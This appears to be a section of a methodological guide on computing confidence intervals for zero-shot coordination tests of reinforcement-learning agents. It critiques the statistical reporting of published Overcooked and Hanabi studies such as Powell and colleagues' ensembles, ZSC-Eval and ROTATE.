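Each person cannot play with every ego agent, so a test with human partners produces an incomplete table. Simmons and colleagues plan to assign each of 100 participants to one ego agent per method, so that ten people play with each agent. They will analyse the scores with a mixed-effects model, which separately estimates the variation between people, between training runs of the same method, and between methods. The same kind of model could replace the bootstrap for artificial partners, but it usually assumes that the deviations are normally distributed.

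### When the partners are other seeds of the same method

A strict test of zero-shot coordination pairs agents from different training runs of one method. Eight runs allow 28 pairings, but the results are not independent. Each agent takes part in seven pairings, so one weak agent lowers a quarter of the scores.

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) point out in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that the usual analysis wrongly treats the pairings as independent. The average over all pairings is still a fair estimate of the method's cross-play score, but the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in that average, is wrong. For two-player games, they propose using each trained agent in only one pairing. Eight agents then give four independent scores, and the standard error is the standard deviation of those four scores divided by √4.

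The remedy takes a lot of computation. Forkel and colleagues used it for their charts, with 4 agents per setting in Hanabi (2 independent pairings), 16 in Yokai (8 pairings) and 48 in Overcooked (24 pairings). For their main Hanabi results, they returned to the usual calculation, partly to match earlier papers and partly because one two-player training run took more than 40 hours on a graphics processor. They report a cross-play score of 24.45 with a standard error of 0.02, against a previous best of 24.30, and say that the improvement appears statistically significant. They may well be right, since the gap is large compared with the reported error, but they calculated that error as if 12 results from four training runs were independent.

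Using each agent once also throws away information. The following figures are for eight training runs, assuming negligible episode noise and the earlier standard deviations of 0.06 for each agent's overall strength and 0.10 for the match between two agents.

| Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|
| All 28 pairings, treated as independent | 0.024 (too small) |
| All 28 pairings, calculated correctly | 0.046 |
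| Four pairings, each agent used once | 0.066 |

A better option is to keep all 28 pairings for the average and estimate the error with a jackknife. The tester leaves out one agent at a time, along with all its pairings, and recomputes the average, which gives eight averages. To get the standard error, the tester adds up the squared distances of these averages from their mean, multiplies the sum by 7/8, and takes the square root.

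Pairing every agent with every other does not bias the average, although it does make the usual standard error too small. Wolski and colleagues adopted the one-pairing rule for their Yokai study, arguing that full pairing would include the three weak seeds among the eight in one set-up in a disproportionate number of pairings and could make the whole set-up look poor. At least one weak agent would appear in 18 of the 28 pairings, or 64%, but a random set of four separate pairings would contain the same share on average.

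The researchers' own intervals may still be too narrow. The interval for pairings between implementations, 4.75 to 4.94, is about a third as wide as the one for pairings within an implementation, 4.61 to 5.17. This is roughly the ratio to expect if the calculation treated the 440 pairings between implementations as independent, which they are not, because each agent takes part in ten of them. The researchers also judged the gap between the two scores by the overlap of these intervals, but an interval for the difference would have been a better check.

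The one-pairing rule also works with held-out partners. Six ego agents could each play with a different partner. The six scores would then be independent and would give a simple interval that applies to new agents and new partners. But in the running example the interval's half-width would be 0.188, compared with 0.136 when every ego agent plays with all ten partners.

### Intervals from very few runs

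The bootstrap resamples the existing runs with replacement, so three runs allow only ten distinct resamples, while six allow 462. With three runs, the lowest one fills all three places in 1/27, or 3.7%, of resamples, and so does the highest. This is more than 2.5%, so the 95% interval extends from the lowest score to the highest. If scores are distributed symmetrically around the true average, all three fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true average only 75% of the time.

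An alternative is the t interval, which extends on either side of the mean by the standard error times a number that is larger for smaller samples. The third column below gives approximate figures for normally distributed run averages.

| Training runs | Distinct resamples | How often a 95% percentile interval is right | Multiplier for a 95% t interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 75% | 4.30 |
| 6 | 462 | 87% | 2.57 |
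| 10 | 92,378 | 90% | 2.26 |

For the six run averages in the bootstrap example, the standard error is 0.021. The t interval is 0.63 ± 2.57 × 0.021, or 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.59 to 0.67 from the bootstrap. The half-width of 0.055 in the variance example used a multiplier of 1.96, which is correct only if the tester knows the true standard deviations. If the tester estimates them from six runs, the half-width would typically be about 0.072.

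Agarwal and colleagues tested bootstrap intervals by drawing small sets of runs from a collection of 200. For scores combined over 26 Atari games, 3 runs per game gave intervals that were too narrow, while 10 gave good intervals. For the average score on a single game, the intervals required at least 20 to 30 runs, and even then, for many games, they contained the true average less than 95% of the time.

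The finding that ten runs are enough does not carry over to a test with held-out partners. Ten runs on each of 26 games produce 260 separately trained agents, but ten ego agents tested with 26 partners are still only ten agents, which is closer to the single-game case.

The t interval assumes that run averages follow a roughly normal distribution, which training runs often do not. Patterson and colleagues describe a standard algorithm, DQN, that failed badly in about 5% of runs on a simple navigation task. At that rate, ten runs have a 60% chance of including no failures. The ten runs in their example included none, and both the t interval and the percentile bootstrap missed the true average. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals. The Bernstein interval, a more cautious method, contained the true average, but it needed as many as 1,000 runs to distinguish DQN from another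 algorithm, while the bootstrap needed 30.

Coordination tests can have the same problem, because a run that settles on an unusual convention can score far below the others. If 5% of runs fail this way, a set of six runs would contain no failures 74% of the time, and no calculation on those six scores could then reveal that failures occur.

With fewer than about ten training runs, the tester should use a t interval on the run averages for claims about the same partners. The tester should also report every run average so that readers can spot outliers. For claims about new partners, the two-way bootstrap is still the best simple choice, but with six runs and ten partners its interval is probably somewhat too narrow. In the running example, a half-width of about 0.15 would be more realistic than 0.136. Three runs are enough to detect large effects but not to distinguish similar methods.

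Many papers report the average plus or minus one standard error instead of a 95% interval. Patterson and colleagues warn that this range can be much narrower. With three normally distributed runs, it contains the true average only 58% of the time.

A confidence interval for the average does not show how well the next agent will do. Patterson and colleagues recommend a tolerance interval for that, which aims to cover a stated share of all the agents a method could produce. Without assumptions about the distribution, a tester needs 46 runs to be 95% confident that at least 90% of agents would score between the lowest and highest scores in those runs. Six runs give only 11% confidence.

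### Reporting the interval

A complete report of the comparison above could read:

With 10 held-out partners and 6 complete training runs per method, method A had a mean normalised return of 0.65 and method B 0.55, a difference of 0.10 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.18). To compute the interval, we averaged the 64 episodes of each pairing, then resampled whole training runs and whole partners 10,000 times, using the same partners for both methods. We held best-response returns fixed.

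Resampling scores does not account for errors in the best-response returns. A tester who has trained several best responses to each partner can repeat the calculation with a different best response and report how much the result changes.

Before publishing, the tester should check the following:

- The report gives the numbers of training runs, partners and episodes separately.
- It states whether the interval allows for new episodes, new ego agents or new partners.
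- Every training run repeats the whole method, including any training of partners.
- The analysis averages the episodes of each pairing before resampling.
- Each draw keeps a training run's results with all partners together, and uses the same partners for every run.
- Each claim that one method beats another has an interval for the difference.
- The report lists the average of every training run.

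## Checking published tests against these steps

Of the published tests with shaped partners, Powell and colleagues' is closest to the design in this guide, because its test partners are ordinary agents trained with random shaping weights. The best methods in that test scored about twice as high as the main baseline. Some of that gain probably comes from training partners that resembled the test partners, but the published details do not show how much. The ZSC-Eval and ROTATE studies document their tests better, and they show how much a ranking depends on the kitchen.

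### Ten agents that vote

Powell and colleagues used three Overcooked kitchens. In Random3, the cooks share one area and can work independently. Random0_Medium and Unident_S separate the cooks and divide the equipment unevenly, so the cooks either have to cooperate or do much better when they do.

Each of the researchers' ego agents is an ensemble, a set of policies that decide together:

1. Choose ten sets of six shaping weights, each weight between 0 and 10.
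2. For each set, use TrajeDi to train a varied group of agents, plus one extra agent that learns to play well with all the others.
3. Keep the ten extra agents, one from each group.
4. At every timestep, take the action that the largest number of the ten agents choose.

Four versions of this method differ only in how they choose the weights. For comparison, the researchers tested an ensemble of ten agents that all trained with the same fixed weights, a single TrajeDi agent, and a single agent trained by Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP). Training lasted 100 million timesteps.

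The researchers trained the test partners with MAPPO on random weights, then evaluated every method over 10 seeds, with 40 rollouts per seed. The table gives the base reward and the half-width of the 90% interval.

| Method | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, Latin hypercube weights | 131.4 ± 1.8 | 58.7 ± 0.4 | 69.7 ± 0.9 |
| Ensemble, weights chosen by a small neural network | 123.2 ± 1.2 | 59.3 ± 0.9 | 78.5 ± 1.0 |
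| Ensemble, weights chosen by a language model | 104.1 ± 1.6 | 47.1 ± 0.8 | 72.5 ± 1.0 |
| Ensemble, uniform random weights | 85.6 ± 1.7 | 49.3 ± 0.7 | 54.2 ± 1.1 |
| Ensemble, fixed weights | 67.4 ± 0.6 | 36.2 ± 0.6 | 35.8 ± 0.6 |
| Single HSP agent | 26.8 ± 3.2 | 14.8 ± 1.5 | 24.9 ± 6.4 |
| Single TrajeDi agent, fixed weights | 20.6 ± 6.2 | 15.0 ± 3.6 | 22.5 ± 8.6 |

All four ensembles with varied weights beat the one with fixed weights in every kitchen, by 27% to 119%. The abstract's range of 62% to 119% covers only the two best methods, Latin hypercube sampling and the small neural network. The researchers call Latin hypercube sampling the most successful, but the neural network has a slightly higher average across the three kitchens, 87.0 points against 86.6.

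They also list the shaped reward each method earned, which shows why a test should count only the base reward. In Random0_Medium, the language model's weights gave the highest shaped reward of any method, 146.1, but the lowest base reward of the four methods with varied weights.

### What voting adds and what varied weights add

Comparing a single agent with the ten-agent ensemble that has fixed weights shows the effect of voting, and then replacing the fixed weights with varied ones shows the effect of the shaping. These are the gains in base reward for the Latin hypercube ensemble.

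| Kitchen | Gain from voting | Further gain from varied weights | Share from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random3 | 46.8 | 64.0 | 42% |
| Random0_Medium | 21.2 | 22.5 | 49% |
| Unident_S | 13.3 | 33.9 | 28% |

Voting therefore accounts for between a quarter and a half of the total improvement. Powell and colleagues write that the ensemble of fixed-weight agents generally improves on the single agent by 40–70%, but the improvements in their tables are 227%, 141% and 59%. The range they quote is close to how far the single agent falls short of the ensemble, which is 37–70%.

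Voting may help for reasons that have little to do with conventions. If an unfamiliar partner leads one agent into a state where it freezes, the other nine can outvote it. The researchers suggest that ensembles are more robust and adaptable, but they did not test what the vote corrects. An ensemble also uses ten times as much training as a single agent, and they did not test a single agent with the same total training.

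The paper has no result for a single agent trained with partners from all ten sets of weights, so it is unclear whether varied weights help an agent that doesn't vote.

The comparison with HSP has the same problem, because it sets a single HSP agent against an ensemble. In Random3, the HSP agent scored 26.8 points and the ensemble scored 131.4. HSP's scores are about the same as those of the single TrajeDi agent, with overlapping intervals in all three kitchens. A fair comparison would use an ensemble of ten HSP agents.

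### How new the test partners were

Powell and colleagues state the six rewarded features and the weight range of 0 to 10 only once, for reward shaping in general. They describe the test partners' weights as randomly selected and unknown to the ego agents. These weights probably cover the same six features and the same range as the training weights. If so, only the weights and seeds were new, and the ensembles with varied weights, unlike the fixed-weight ensemble, had practised with partners of the same type.

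The result is still useful because it suggests that practice with partners who have varied preferences helps an agent work with new partners whose preferences come from the same range. It does not show that the agent can handle reward shaping in general, because no partner had a penalty or bonus for an event outside the list.

Two of the four methods, the small neural network and the language model, may also have had indirect access to the test partners. Both were guided by 41 earlier results, but the researchers do not say which partners produced them. If those partners were also in the final test, the researchers had in effect tuned both methods on them.

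Latin hypercube and uniform sampling use no earlier results, so this problem does not affect them. The Latin hypercube ensemble beat the uniform one by 54%, 19% and 29% in the three kitchens. However, the paper describes no repeated draws, and another draw of ten sets might have narrowed the gap. The uniform weights for being close to soup averaged 7.6 instead of about 5, and three of the ten uniform sets performed very poorly during training in Random3.

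### The missing number of partners

Powell and colleagues do not say how many test partners they used. Although they built on ZSC-Eval's code, they do not describe a competence check. They also do not report best-response returns, so readers can't tell whether 58.7 points in Random0_Medium is close to the most anyone could earn with those partners. A competence check would have been especially useful here because three of the six features are bonuses for position, which a partner can collect without cooking.

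The phrase "10 seeds" is also ambiguous, since it could mean ten retrained ensembles, ten sets of partners or ten sets of games. The researchers write that they trained their agents and then evaluated them over 10 seeds, which best fits ten sets of games. Retraining would also have taken a lot of compute, since ten ensembles need 100 groups of agents for each method in each kitchen.

They also do not explain what the 90% intervals resample, but the intervals are so narrow that they probably cover only new games with the same agents and partners. Suppose the base reward varies between partners with a standard deviation of 20 points, the usual value of one soup. An interval that allowed for new partners would then have a half-width of 1.645 × 20/√n, where n is the number of partners. To reach the published half-width of 1.82 points, the test would need about 330 partners.

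This matters most for the close comparisons. Latin hypercube sampling leads the neural network by 8.2 points in Random3 and trails it by 8.8 in Unident_S, and either difference could disappear with new partners or retrained agents. The advantage over the fixed-weight ensemble is more credible because it is larger and appears in all three kitchens. However, the four methods share one baseline per kitchen, so a weak baseline would make all four look good, and the results amount to three comparisons rather than twelve.

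### Weights that Latin hypercube sampling cannot produce

Each weight drawn by Latin hypercube sampling must average between 4.5 and 5.5, but three of the published averages fall outside that range. The same table also contains an impossible standard deviation.

| Feature | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Placing an ingredient in a pot | **3.5** | 3.21 |
| Picking up a dish | 5.3 | 3.13 |
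| Picking up soup | 5.0 | 2.87 |
| Being close to the dish dispenser | **3.8** | 2.78 |
| Being close to a pot | **5.9** | 3.14 |
| Being close to soup | 5.2 | **4.29** |

The values in bold are impossible. Rounding the weights to whole numbers would not explain the averages, because a value from the lowest tenth would still become 0 or 1. Combining the samples from three kitchens would not explain them either, because the average of three numbers between 4.5 and 5.5 is also between 4.5 and 5.5.

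The largest possible standard deviation is 3.50, which occurs when the ten values are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, but the table lists 4.29 for being close to soup. The paper also gives the average standard deviation of these weights as 2.95 in the main text and 3.24 in the appendix.

Powell and colleagues publish only these summaries and not the Latin hypercube sets, so readers can't tell from the paper which weights produced the 131.4 points. The scores may still be correct.

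### ZSC-Eval's benchmark

In ZSC-Eval (2024), Wang and colleagues compared seven methods in nine Overcooked kitchens. Five were the methods from their human experiment, and the other two were TrajeDi and E3T. E3T trains an agent with a partner that mixes the agent's own policy with random actions. They ran the methods that use a training population at three population sizes, which gives 27 rankings, one for each kitchen and size. HSP came first in 13 of them and MEP in eight, while plain self-play came last in 22.

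The top and bottom places in this ranking need caution. HSP, at the top, had the advantage of similar training partners, as noted earlier. The self-play agents, at the bottom, trained for 10 million timesteps, while the ego agents of Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and TrajeDi trained for 50 to 100 million, so shorter training may explain some of self-play's disadvantage. The 27 rankings also come from only nine kitchens. In addition, the self-play and E3T agents have no population to vary.

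The choice of kitchen strongly affected how much the methods' scores differed. In Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, two of the standard layouts, the methods scored almost the same, and even self-play did well. The researchers concluded that these kitchens need too few cooperative strategies. They added harder kitchens, such as Blocked Corridor, where a passage one person wide is the only connection between the two halves. They also added several recipes to three older layouts. The differences between methods grew in both cases, but a larger training population clearly helped only with several recipes.

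ROTATE evaluates two of the same methods, Fictitious Co-Play and COLE, with a different set of test partners, and its results fit this pattern.

| Kitchen | Fictitious Co-Play | COLE |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 181.6 | 172.7 |
| Forced Coordination | 83.1 | 77.7 |
| Coordination Ring | 78.3 | 101.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 72.1 | 50.0 |

The two methods again score close together in the first two kitchens and far apart in the others. But the first two kitchens can still be useful for other comparisons. In Forced Coordination, the scores of all seven methods in the ROTATE study range from 36.3 to 107.0. Before choosing kitchens, a tester should therefore run a small pilot with the methods being compared, using partners from a separate pool.

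Wang and colleagues suggest that scores may be lower with more skilled partners because current methods do not produce enough varied experts to train with. Larger training populations also helped less with these partners. The difference in scores could also arise because a weak partner does little, so an agent that mostly works alone comes close to the best response. The researchers did not test the two explanations against each other.

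The football results are clearer about self-play than about the other methods.

| Method | Share of the best-response return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TrajeDi | 0.81 | 0.75 to 0.89 |
| HSP | 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| MEP | 0.78 | 0.71 to 0.85 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.78 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| COLE | 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| E3T | 0.66 | 0.59 to 0.74 |
| Self-play | 0.20 | 0.14 to 0.24 |

The test used only three training runs per method. This is enough to show that self-play agents fail with these partners, but not to rank the top five methods, whose scores differ by at most 0.06.

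### ROTATE's comparison

In the current version of the ROTATE paper, Wang and colleagues compare ROTATE with six other methods on six tasks. All methods trained for the same number of environment interactions, so one of the doubts about the ZSC-Eval benchmark does not apply here. ROTATE has the highest mean return on five of the six tasks, whether returns are raw or normalised.

The table compares ROTATE's raw return with that of its best rival. The last column gives a rough, cautious estimate of the uncertainty in the difference. It multiplies the width of each published interval by the square root of the number of partners, then combines the two methods' half-widths. That factor is the largest correction that resampling separately for each partner could require.

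| Task | ROTATE | Best rival | Difference | Cautious half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging (% of food) | 89.5 | CoMeDi, 85.8 | +3.7 | 3.5 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | CoMeDi, 145.2 | +29.9 | 8.0 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | Minimax Return, 258.6 | −6.9 | 11.9 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | PAIRED, 75.3 | +7.9 | 4.5 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | CoMeDi, 111.6 | +3.9 | 6.0 |
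| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | CoMeDi, 103.5 | +3.5 | 6.8 |

With these particular partners, ROTATE's lead is clear in Cramped Room and Counter Circuit and only just clear in Level-Based Foraging. Its small leads over CoMeDi in the last two kitchens could be due to chance. A random ROTATE run is more likely than not to beat a random run of the rival method in 35 of the 36 pairings of task and rival.

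The exception is Minimax Return in Asymmetric Advantages. That method trains its ego agent with partners that try to keep the team's return low, so the agent learns not to depend on anyone. This works well in a kitchen where each cook can make soup alone. Where teamwork is essential, Minimax Return comes last of the seven methods, with 36.3 points in Forced Coordination and 19.0% of the food in Level-Based Foraging. Its win in Asymmetric Advantages therefore reflects the kitchen more than an ability to coordinate. The win is also uncertain, because ROTATE's chance of beating Minimax Return there is 0.44, with an interval of 0.36 to 0.52, which includes 0.5.

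ROTATE has the highest worst-partner score on five tasks, including Cramped Room, where it scores only 0.34. Self-play agents from separate training runs cooperate almost perfectly in that kitchen, so testing only with them as partners would not have revealed this weakness.

When paired with the imitation model of human players, ROTATE came first in only two of the five kitchens, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. In the other three, it scored within 0.03 of the best, and no rival was clearly ahead. Most rivals did badly in at least one kitchen. Fictitious Co-Play, for example, scored 0.24 in Cramped Room, where ROTATE scored 0.84. The results with this second kind of partner support the claim that ROTATE is consistently good, but not that it is the best in nearly every kitchen.

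### Later tests

Shaped partners have not become standard. The clearest recent example is the October 2026 test by Yang and colleagues, who compared seven methods in four burrito kitchens. None of the seven trains its ego agent with partners that have different event preferences, so none had the advantage that HSP has in ZSC-Eval. In this respect, their test is fairer than the other three.

Their own method, PIP, predicts where an unseen partner is and what it will do next. It had the highest mean task reward in all four kitchens, but by very different margins. These are the rewards with standard errors.

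| Kitchen | PIP | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 249.0 ± 12.2 | GOAT, 165.5 ± 10.6 |
| Ring | 125.8 ± 5.6 | GOAT, 77.3 ± 5.9 |
| Hallway | 78.1 ± 5.3 | GOAT, 61.5 ± 5.1 |
| Forced coordination | 25.4 ± 8.9 | ERS, 24.0 ± 4.3 |

In the last kitchen, the results don't show a clear difference between the methods. The protocol description doesn't say how many training runs were used, so the standard errors may not include variation between training runs. A separate experiment with 66 people supports the overall result. They played with PIP and two competing methods, GAMMA and GOAT, and they earned the most with PIP and ranked it first most often.

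*CooT* (2025) addresses a different confound, the bonuses that the ego agents themselves receive in training. It includes versions of HSP and MEP trained on the base reward alone, which show how much those methods' performance depends on the bonuses. Without these versions, comparing methods trained with different bonuses would mix the effect of the method with the effect of the bonuses.

*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tests its agents with partners from a separate population, which is the same size as the training population and was trained by the same procedure. Only the seeds are new, so this is the easiest degree of held-out testing. The paper reports a standard deviation, which describes how much scores vary but not how uncertain the mean is.

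Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used no shaped partners either. They paired agents from different seeds of the same method, then tested with an imitation model and with 73 people. People are the right partners for testing their claim about human teammates. Their method scored highest with people in the two kitchens tested, although it had never trained in either. They would need shaped or hand-written partners to show whether the agent also adapts to machines that behave differently.

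### The three tests compared

| Step | Powell and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, ZSC-Eval | Wang and colleagues, ROTATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of partner | Shaped agents | Shaped agents, including earlier versions | Self-play agents (some shaped), BRDiv agents, hand-written agents |
| Number of partners | Not stated | 20 or 30 per kitchen; 6 in football | 9 to 13 per task |
| Competence | No check described | At least one delivery with the best response | Best-response return published for every partner |
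| What was new to the ego agents | Weights and seeds, apparently from the training range | Event preferences for most methods; mainly weights and seeds for HSP | Depends on the method; Fictitious Co-Play had trained with similar self-play agents |
| Training runs per method | Unclear; "10 seeds" | 5; 3 in football | 6 in the main comparison |
| Games | 40 rollouts per seed | 50 per partner and run; 10 per combination of partners in football | 64 per partner and run |
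| Main score | Raw base reward | Interquartile mean of normalised returns | Mean normalised return |
| Interval | 90%; resampled unit not stated | 95%; resampled unit not stated | 95%; training runs resampled separately for each partner |
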